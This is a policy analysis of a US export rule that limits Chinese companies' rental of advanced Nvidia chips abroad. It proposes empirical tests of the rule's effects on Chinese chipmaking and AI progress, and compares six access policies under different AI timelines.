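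A study could compare monthly imports of AI servers, new loans and data centre construction in the two groups. If the extra licences matter, growth should slow more in Malaysia, Thailand and the others than in Norway and South Africa. The difference would measure only the effect of the additional requirement, which covers nearly all buyers in the five countries. It would not capture the effect of the whole rule, because a data centre that serves ByteDance on a large scale needs a licence in Norway as well as in Malaysia.

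Imports might fall because smugglers and hidden Chinese customers had been using Malaysia, or because honest buyers were waiting for paperwork. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from the additional requirement, so researchers can compare them with other operators in the same country. If imports fell just as much at Malaysian operators with no Chinese customers, paperwork would be the more likely cause.

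Customers who move work between countries can distort the result. If ByteDance moved 10,000 chips' worth of work from Malaysia to Norway, the difference between the two countries would change by 20,000 chips while the total stayed the same. The Entity List additions of 23 November could also reduce imports in Southeast Asia but not in Norway. Two countries are also a very small comparison group, especially since no one has explained why BIS dropped them.

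One remedy is to compare Malaysia with a synthetic control, a weighted average of many other countries whose combined imports closely tracked Malaysia's before the rule. BIS can also still add countries to the list. If it adds several at different times, each addition is a new test, and an unrelated event is much less likely to explain all the results. Trade records should allow a first estimate by mid-2027.

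### Whether orders or memory limit Chinese output

The long-term story holds only if Chinese output rises along with orders. Under the short-term story, prices rise and waits get longer. Buyers were already queuing in 2026, which favours the short-term story for now.

Futurum's *Escape Velocity*, an analysis by a technology consultancy, concludes that the supply of memory stacks limits Huawei more than the supply of processors does. Each Ascend 910C needs eight stacks. In Futurum's figures, CXMT's output grows 20.6-fold in eleven quarters and Huawei's processor output grows 13.9-fold in nine. At those rates, about 32% and 34% per quarter, memory wouldn't catch up with processors soon.

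The February deadline can be used to test how much Chinese chip production responds to demand, because some companies that lose rentals will try to buy Chinese chips instead. If prices then rise by 20% and output rises only 2% above earlier forecasts, the elasticity of supply is 0.1 and something other than demand is holding production back. If output instead rises 20% above forecasts, the elasticity is 1 and extra demand raises production substantially. The test works only if nothing else changes supply at the same time, but Huawei's new chips, a change in memory prices or the rule's measure on foreign factories could each do so.

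A larger problem is that nobody knows Chinese chip output precisely enough to detect a 5% rise. Feith, in a text published by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites IFP's estimate that Huawei would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026. That is roughly 155,000 to 400,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's estimate is 880,000, more than twice the top of that range, though some of the difference may come from which chips each group counts.

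Watching individual factories would be more practical. SMIC reports each quarter how much of its capacity is in use, but it doesn't separate AI chips from the rest. For memory, the key figure is the share of CXMT's wafers that goes into HBM. If ByteDance and Alibaba signed purchase agreements for several years, and CXMT then moved wafers from ordinary memory to HBM ahead of its earlier schedule, that would be strong evidence for the long-term story. If CXMT kept to its schedule while Ascend prices climbed, the limit would be equipment or skill.

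Researchers should be able to answer the question for 2027 with reasonable confidence by the end of that year. The answer for the period after memory production has expanded matters more, but no study can provide it before 2028.

### Whether renters buy fewer Chinese chips

Denial leads to more orders for Huawei only if companies had been renting Nvidia chips in place of buying Chinese ones. Researchers can test this by comparing heavy and light renters:

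$$y_{ft} = \beta\,(E_f \times \text{After}_t) + \theta_f + \delta_t + \varepsilon_{ft}$$

*y* is the logarithm of company *f*'s orders for Chinese chips in quarter *t*, so changes in *y* are roughly percentage changes in orders. *E* is the share of the company's computing power that it rented abroad in 2025, and After equals 1 once the rule is in force and 0 before. θ removes permanent differences between companies, δ removes changes that affect every company in the same quarter, and ε is the remaining variation. The main estimate is β, the extra growth in orders at a company that had rented all its computing power abroad, compared with one that had rented none.

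Suppose a company that rented 60% of its computing power increases its orders by 50%, and one that rented 10% increases them by 30%. In simple percentages, β is the 20-point difference in order growth divided by the 50-point difference in renting, or 0.4. A clearly positive β would favour the long-term story, while a value near zero would suggest that ending rentals adds few orders.

The main weakness is that only about ten Chinese developers matter much, and ordinary statistical formulas are unreliable for such a small group. A permutation test is safer. There are 252 ways to divide ten companies into two groups of five. A researcher calculates the difference in orders between the two groups for each division, then checks where the real division into heavy and light renters ranks. If its difference is among the 12 largest, a random division would rank that high less than 5% of the time.

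There may also be no unaffected companies. Tencent's Martin Lau said the rule "sets everyone back in China", the Associated Press reported. A light renter that had planned to expand abroad in 2027 also loses something, and may order more Ascends as a result. The estimate of β would then be too small. Alibaba also complicates the comparison because it rents abroad but has its own chip designer, so its orders would have grown anyway.

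Since Huawei and others are rationing their chips, the study should measure orders and deposits instead of deliveries. Two companies could receive the same number of Ascends even if one had ordered five times as many. Total spending is easier to find but less informative. Alibaba's capital expenditure was already growing before the rule existed, rising 60% from a year earlier to 50.5 billion yuan in July to September 2026. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, published in September, forecast that Chinese AI investment would reach 932 billion yuan in 2026 and more than 1.2 trillion in 2027. That forecast is a useful baseline because it predates the rule, but if investment reached 1.4 trillion in 2027, higher chip prices alone could explain the difference.

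Data centre leases may give an earlier sign. Everlyn and colleagues track more than 1,000 buildings in China, run by over 60 operators. If heavy renters lease more space at home in early 2027, they have found or expect to find chips to put in it, although a lease doesn't show whose chips they are. Researchers could also look for early signs in software by recording how soon each developer releases a version of a new model for Ascend chips, and whether the developer reports training on them. These signs could appear by mid-2027, while reliable order figures may take until 2028.

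### Where Chinese developers trained their best models

Losing 30% of total computing power does far more damage if the rented chips did most of the training. The argument that a cut-off would slow Chinese AI in the short term is therefore strongest if leading developers did their largest training runs abroad and have nothing comparable at home. If they had already moved those runs to clusters inside China, a cut-off would mostly affect less important work, and more of its effect would come from any boost to Chinese chipmakers.

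A study could take the 20 most capable Chinese models released between January 2025 and November 2026, estimate how much computing power each took to train, and find out where the developer trained it. The study should add up computing power instead of counting models, because one very large run can use more chips than ten small ones. Nscale's filings, news reports and former employees can help locate some of the runs.

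Many of the runs' locations will remain unknown, but the answer doesn't have to be exact. Suppose all 20 runs were the same size, and researchers traced nine to rented clusters and three to clusters in China but couldn't place the other eight. The rented share would then be between 45% and 85%. Even the lower figure would be well above the 30% average for all Chinese computing power.

Cloud companies already have most of the missing information. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that their billing systems record what kind of chips a customer uses, for how many hours and with what network connections. Software has also used power and network data to tell AI training apart from other work with 95% accuracy, but only for customers who weren't trying to disguise it. Telling a language model from one of the recommender systems that the rule exempts is harder. Each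 provider also has records only for its own customers, so a training run that moved from Oracle to a Malaysian company would be split between two companies' records.

BIS is in the best position to answer this question, since outsiders will probably never be able to estimate more than a wide range. Data centres that want to keep large Chinese customers have to apply for licences by 17 February, and BIS could ask each applicant what it has hosted since 2025. It could then publish one combined percentage without naming anyone.

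### How many months a given loss costs

Both sides make predictions about Chinese progress that evaluators can check. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and competes with Chinese developers, argues that tighter limits on chips could help give democracies a commanding lead by 2028. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper published by a US congressional commission on China, finds that Chinese developers narrowed the gap despite having far less computing power. It attributes this partly to their open models, which improve through wide use and then attract more users. If Luong is right, losing chips should delay Chinese developers by relatively few months.

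The simplest design is to watch whether the gap between American and Chinese models grows, but it would take a long time to give a clear answer. Epoch AI has measured gaps between 4 and 14 months since 2023. If the gap typically varies by 3 months around its average, the number of model releases that a study needs in order to detect a change of *δ* months is about

$$n = \left(\frac{2.8 \times 3}{\delta}\right)^2.$$

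The 2.8 reflects the usual standards of a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change. A five-month increase would be detectable after three releases. A two-month increase, which is closer to what the rule should cause, would take 18 releases, or almost two years if Chinese developers together release about ten major models a year. It would take longer in practice, because models from the same period share many advantages and problems.

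The gap would also grow if American companies sped up, so it would be better to record when Chinese developers reach fixed levels of ability and compare those dates with forecasts made before February 2027. Comparing heavy cloud renters with light ones would help remove the effect of anything that slowed all Chinese developers, such as tighter safeguards against distillation. But those safeguards seem to have hit Z.ai and Moonshot particularly hard. If both turn out to be heavy renters, the comparison can't separate the effect of the safeguards from the effect of losing cloud access.

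A controlled experiment avoids most of these problems. A research institute or an American developer could give several equally good teams the same task, such as raising a small model's score on a set of programming problems. It would randomly choose half of the teams to receive half as many chips as the others, and measure how much longer they took to reach the same score. If they took only slightly longer, engineers can largely work around a shortage. If they took twice as long or fell further behind each month, the larger estimates of delay are more plausible. The experiment could produce results within six months. It wouldn't capture the problems of running tens of thousands of chips together, and a team that knows the experiment will soon end may not behave like a company with a permanent shortage.

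### What access has told American intelligence agencies

Only the government can find out how much it has learned from Chinese companies' use of rented chips, and it could do so in a few months with records it already has.

One way is to give two groups of analysts what the agencies knew at some past date, such as January 2026, but withhold from one group anything that came from cloud providers. Each group would estimate how much computing power the leading Chinese developers were using and when their next models would appear. Reviewers would compare the estimates with what happened. If both groups missed the release dates by about four months, the cloud material added little, but if the group that had it missed by only one month, access was useful, at least for that purpose. Analysts who know the outcome would spoil the test, so the agencies would have to choose people who had not worked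 on Chinese AI. That may make both groups worse at the task.

The reviewers should also count the decisions that depended on this material, because a correct forecast has little value if nobody acted on it. Agencies have a reason to defend their sources, so the intelligence committees in Congress or an inspector general would be better judges than the people who collected the information.

If the August review required BIS enforcement staff to list the countries where Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips, the Commerce Department probably had no complete list before then. This is only a small hint about what the government as a whole knew, because the intelligence agencies may have had a list and not shared it. The test should treat American and foreign data centres separately, because the November rule affects only those abroad.

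## Choosing between cutting off and permitting access before the evidence is in

Data centres abroad need licences by 17 February 2027 to keep large Chinese customers, and no study of the November rule can produce results before then. BIS can't wait for evidence, because after that date a customer is cut off whether BIS refuses the application or ignores it. Until the evidence improves, a good policy would work tolerably well however strongly Chinese chipmakers respond, and Washington could change it.

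### Six policies and what each assumes

A full cut-off would bar Chinese companies from data centres both abroad and in the United States. It makes sense if Chinese chipmakers can't expand much in response, or if the next few years matter far more than later ones. Closing the data centres in the United States to them would require the Remote Access Security Act. BIS could lift the ban later by granting licences, but Chinese companies would hesitate to rely on American chips again, and any chip factories built in the meantime would remain.

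Permitting access makes sense if cutting it off would help Chinese chipmakers a lot by sending them customers, and if there is enough time for that help to matter. Washington could end access at any time, but it could not take back the models that Chinese companies had already trained.

Washington could instead let Chinese companies rent only in US data centres, and make the operators identify these customers and report large training runs. The effect depends on whether Chinese companies accept American surveillance, which they seem to have avoided so far. If none did, the policy would amount to a full cut-off. It also needs a cap on the total they can rent, because otherwise it would amount to unrestricted access with better records if all of them accepted. If BIS refused most licences abroad, the present rules would come close to this policy, but without the monitoring or the cap.

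A US-only policy would also have to address Chinese ownership of data centres in the United States. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, points out that US rules let Chinese companies in the United States buy AI chips without a licence. Aivres, the American affiliate of the blacklisted server maker Inspur and a main supplier to Megaspeed, does so. A Chinese company that owns its data centre would be reporting on itself, with no independent cloud provider to report on its use.

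A volume threshold, like the one in the November rule, exempts small rentals on the assumption that they are harmless, and relies on providers to notice when one customer is behind several contracts. BIS can easily change the threshold. In May 2026 Tan suggested that BIS examine applications only for clusters big enough to train a leading model, while applying strict customer checks to companies on the Entity List. If training a leading model takes 20,000 B200s, that threshold would be 720 million TPP, or 60 times the present limit. Ordinary commercial customers would hardly notice it, but a large developer could stay under it by splitting its rentals among just a few contracts.

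BIS could also let Chinese companies rent older chips such as the H200, but not Blackwells. The older chips would have to be good enough to keep customers from switching to Huawei without letting them keep up with American developers. BIS has applied a similar performance limit to chip sales since January, but rentals are easier to end. A company that rented H200s instead of the same number of Blackwells would have about 60% less computing power. It could make up the difference by renting more, so this policy also needs a cap on quantity. BIS would also have to raise the performance limit as Huawei's chips improved.

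The remaining option is to permit rentals and announce what would end them. The trigger might be a blockade of Taiwan, or a Chinese model that could break into Chrome as often as the best American ones. American agencies would have to notice the event in time, and the government would already need the legal power to end rentals when it happened. Because the trigger would be public, Chinese developers would also know which capabilities to hide.

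### Who argues for what

*Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud* (May 2023), a joint analysis by the American research centres CNAS and CSET, advised against controlling cloud access for everyone in China because such a control did not look feasible and might do harm. Since BIS did not treat cloud computing as an export, CSET saw only one legal route, restricting what American people and companies could do for Chinese customers. A foreign provider could avoid that restriction by taking Americans off its China sales team, and no other country had equivalent rules. Providers also had no duty to find out where their customers were or which chips those customers used.

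The second part of the analysis, from about June 2023, examined a narrower ban on serving China's military, security and intelligence services. It would cover slow chips as well as fast ones. In December 2022, Congress had given BIS the power to impose such a ban. CSET thought such targeted measures might be more feasible, but warned that it was almost impossible to be sure that any Chinese company was purely commercial. The problem is real, since Tan counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that have sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries.

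The November rule avoids most of the obstacles that CSET and CNAS described. It attaches the condition to the chip, so it reaches a French company's data centre in Indonesia even if no American works there, and it requires the operator to identify its users. CSET and CNAS worried mainly that American providers would lose business to foreign rivals, but that harm is smaller when the rivals use Nvidia chips and face the same rule. Their advice is now weak evidence against controls abroad, though it still has some force for data centres in the United States, which the rule doesn't cover.

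The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, wants Congress to fill that gap. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief that appears to date from mid-2026, argues that the Senate bill is too narrow because it covers only customers who rent the machines directly. A Chinese developer could train the same model on a managed platform, where the provider runs the training software and the customer brings the data. The House version is broader and appears to cover finished software, which might also let BIS restrict foreign access to American AI models. IAPS doesn't oppose including that power but wants Congress to set its limits carefully.

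IAPS estimates that rented chips could increase China's computing power by at least 60% in 2026. This estimate uses King's lower bound of 670,000 rented H100 equivalents, so it implies that China has only about 1.1 million at home. With ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million, the same rentals would add 37%. Either increase is large enough to justify the authority that IAPS wants, but BIS would still have to decide how strictly to use it.

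In Congress, members of both parties want to stop the rentals. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, welcomed the rule on the day BIS announced it and said that the best American chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). On 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, called Chinese use of American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand unacceptable (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). A year earlier, Senator McCormick's office (2025) quoted the Democrat Ron Wyden calling remote access "a major weakness in America’s national security policy".

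Moolenaar and Scott mainly argue that the United States should treat sales and rentals alike. But permitting both would also be consistent, and neither of them discussed whether a cut-off would bring Huawei more customers. McGuire also called the November rule a positive step, and his case is more complete because he bases it on forecasts of Huawei's output.

*AI Export Controls*, which the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, seems to have published in late 2024, argued that broad controls on cloud access would raise costs for American universities, because they would need licences for foreign students who used controlled chips. It proposed that Congress instead restrict particular dangerous uses, such as autonomous drones and targeting systems. The cost to universities is a good reason to draft the Remote Access Security Act carefully, but it has little bearing on the November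 rule, which covers data centres abroad. Restricting only dangerous uses would be difficult because a cloud provider often can't tell what a customer's model is for.

Nvidia wants wide access to its chips and called the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule misguided, but its stated principles are compatible with some limits. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology. He also said that Americans should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country. Renting China a limited number of older chips would fit both principles, though Huang doesn't discuss renting in the written statement. Nvidia also has a financial interest in wide access.

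Tan gives the fullest account of both sides, and warns that controls could do more harm than good if they came too early or covered too much. But Tan thinks Washington will eventually have to restrict cloud access if it wants to keep China away from the most advanced AI. In Tan's view, it should then apply the restrictions to foreign and American data centres at the same time.

### How AI timing changes the answer

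AI may at some point become decisive, meaning that the country with the best systems gains an economic or military advantage that others can't quickly undo. If so, China's computing power would matter most in the years just before that point. Chinese factories would have little time to respond to a cut-off if that point comes before 2030, but plenty if it comes in the 2040s.

The crossover model can be used to estimate this roughly. In the earlier example, a full cut-off leaves China 18% short of computing power before Chinese factories respond, and domestic chips supply a third of the total. Suppose that in the weak case the cut-off raises domestic output by 5% after five years and no further, and that in the strong case domestic output grows by 70% a year instead of 60%. The table shows the net effect on Chinese computing power after three years, in early 2030, and after ten. The ten-year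 figure represents the long timeline, but the gain in the strong case would be even larger by the 2040s if the faster growth lasted.

| | After 3 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Weak response | −17% | −16% |
| Strong response | −11% | +10% |

The timing of decisive AI systems changes the answer only if China responds strongly to a cut-off, in which case the cut-off would leave it with more computing power from about 2034. Someone who is certain of a strong response should favour a cut-off if the chance of decisive systems by 2030 is above about 46%, and oppose it otherwise. If the response is weak, a cut-off leaves China with less computing power on either timeline.

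Forecasters disagree widely about the date. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which AI systems overtake the best human AI researchers during 2027. Anthropic also treats the next few years as crucial, arguing for tighter chip limits to secure a lead by 2028. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked 2,778 researchers in late 2023 when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A straight line between those points puts the chance by 2030 at 16%, far below the 46% that would justify a cut-off if the response were strong.

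The survey is a weak basis for policy. It is three years old, and AI has advanced a lot since. The answers also depended heavily on wording, with the date for a 50% chance moving from 2047 to 2116 when the question was about automating every occupation instead of every task. And a system could be militarily decisive, for instance at hacking, long before it could do everything a person can. *AI 2027* has a different weakness. It is a detailed story about one possible future, and such a story can be unlikely as a whole even if each step is plausible.

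The choice depends less on when decisive systems arrive than the debate suggests. A strong response requires 35% more Chinese chips after five years, while studies of earlier controls suggest 0% to 15%. On these numbers, even someone who is sure that decisive systems won't arrive before the 2040s should oppose a cut-off only if the chance of a strong response is above about 60%. But that threshold falls below 30% if Chinese companies replace 70% of what they lose with other foreign chips, because the cut-off then takes away less.

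### The six policies in four cases

The next table applies the same calculation to all six policies. It shows how much each policy changes Chinese computing power compared with free access, after three years for short timelines and ten years for long ones. A policy counts as tolerable if it leaves China with at least 5% less computing power in both short-timeline cases and no more than 5% extra in either long-timeline case.

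| Policy | Short timeline, weak response | Short timeline, strong response | Long timeline, weak response | Long timeline, strong response | Tolerable in all four? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cut-off | −17% | −11% | −16% | +10% | No |
| Free access | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | No |
| US data centres only, capped and monitored | −9% | −6% | −8% | +5% | Yes, barely |
| Volume threshold with many leaks | −8% | −2% | −7% | +19% | No |
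| Older chips only, capped | −10% | −7% | −10% | +3% | Yes |
| Cut-off on a stated trigger | −9% | −8% | 0% | 0% | Only if the trigger works |

These figures depend on several guesses. One is that under the US-only policy, half of the rentals would move to the United States, which would also halve the response of Chinese chipmakers. Another is that under the older-chips policy, companies would lose 60% of their rented computing power and replace 40% of the loss. This policy would also halve the chipmakers' response, because an H200 is still much better than most of Huawei's chips and many customers would keep renting. The trigger is assumed to have an even chance of cutting off access after two years if timelines are short, and never to do so if they are long. If the chance were one in four instead, the trigger's two short-timeline figures would be about −4%, which is too small to count as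 tolerable.

The volume threshold does badly because the calculation assumes that leaks halve the loss but not the extra orders for Chinese chips, as in the earlier example of a half-effective rule. If those orders also fell by half, the threshold would do about as well as the US-only policy. So if BIS keeps the November rule, it has good reason either to enforce the rule strictly or to reassure the customers it means to allow. Five-year licences for permitted rentals would give those customers less reason to switch to Huawei than one-year licences would.

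A policy that is tolerable in every case may not be the best choice. Suppose there is a 20% chance of short timelines and, separately, a 15% chance of a strong response. A full cut-off then reduces Chinese computing power by 13% on average, the older-chips policy by 8% and the US-only policy by 7%. The older-chips policy would overtake the full cut-off only if the chance of a strong response exceeded about 56%. A full cut-off is therefore the better bet for someone who cares only about Chinese computing power and accepts the evidence so far.

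The two middle policies make sense only if their other benefits are worth about as much as removing another 5% or 6% of Chinese computing power. Both keep some income for American companies and some leverage over Chinese ones, and the US-only policy may also improve intelligence gathering. The two policies can be combined. Washington could let identified Chinese customers rent older chips in US data centres, up to a cap, and announce what would end the arrangement. Beijing might refuse to let its companies take part, as it did with H200 sales, and the result would then be a full cut-off.

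### Signs that should change the policy

Memory production would give the clearest warning of a strong Chinese response. CXMT is forecast to reach 100,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2028. If it got there a year early, after ByteDance or Alibaba had promised to buy Chinese chips for several years, cutting off access would probably be speeding up Chinese production.

Reopening rentals would only partly solve the problem, because CXMT wouldn't dismantle its new production lines. It would help most if Washington acted while the expansion was contracted but not yet built. After that, limits on chipmaking machines would do more. McGuire expects Congress to pass the MATCH Act by the end of 2026. The act would ban exports to China of all ASML's immersion lithography machines, the most advanced chipmaking tools China can still buy. If the ban works, a strong Chinese response becomes less likely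 and cutting off rented chips becomes safer. But the effect would take time, because Chinese factories already own several hundred of these machines.

Faster AI progress would be a reason to tighten the limits on cloud access. If the best models' scores on Epoch AI's index rose twice as fast as they do now for a year, or if AI systems began to run most AI research with little human help, decisive systems before 2030 would look more likely. Washington should then lower any cap on Chinese rentals before Chinese developers finish training their next models. Two years of much slower progress would be a reason to relax the limits, particularly if Chinese chip output was also growing faster than expected.

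Chinese models' hacking skill deserves separate attention because it could become dangerous before their general ability does. It would be reasonable to end access to the newest chips once a Chinese model gained full control in ten of the 41 British and American browser tests, half as many as the best American models. Evaluators can run the tests within days of a model's release, but its training is finished by then. A better trigger would combine the test results with cloud providers' reports of unusually large training runs.

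Some findings would be reasons to improve enforcement rather than change policy. If Chinese companies replaced most of their lost rentals with smuggled Nvidia chips, stricter licence terms for data centres that follow the rules would achieve little. If many of the companies moved to American providers, Congress would need to decide quickly whether to monitor them, cap their use or turn them away. And if Beijing restricted rare earths again and offered to stop in return for licences, Washington would need to know how many rentals it could safely concede.

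BIS should record these thresholds before the results arrive and set a date to review them, such as February 2028. Otherwise almost any result could seem to support the policy already in place. If Chinese chip output grew quickly, supporters of the cut-off could call it proof that the limits should be tighter, and opponents could call it proof that they had backfired. A forecast made in early 2027 of how much China would produce anyway would make either claim much harder to make.
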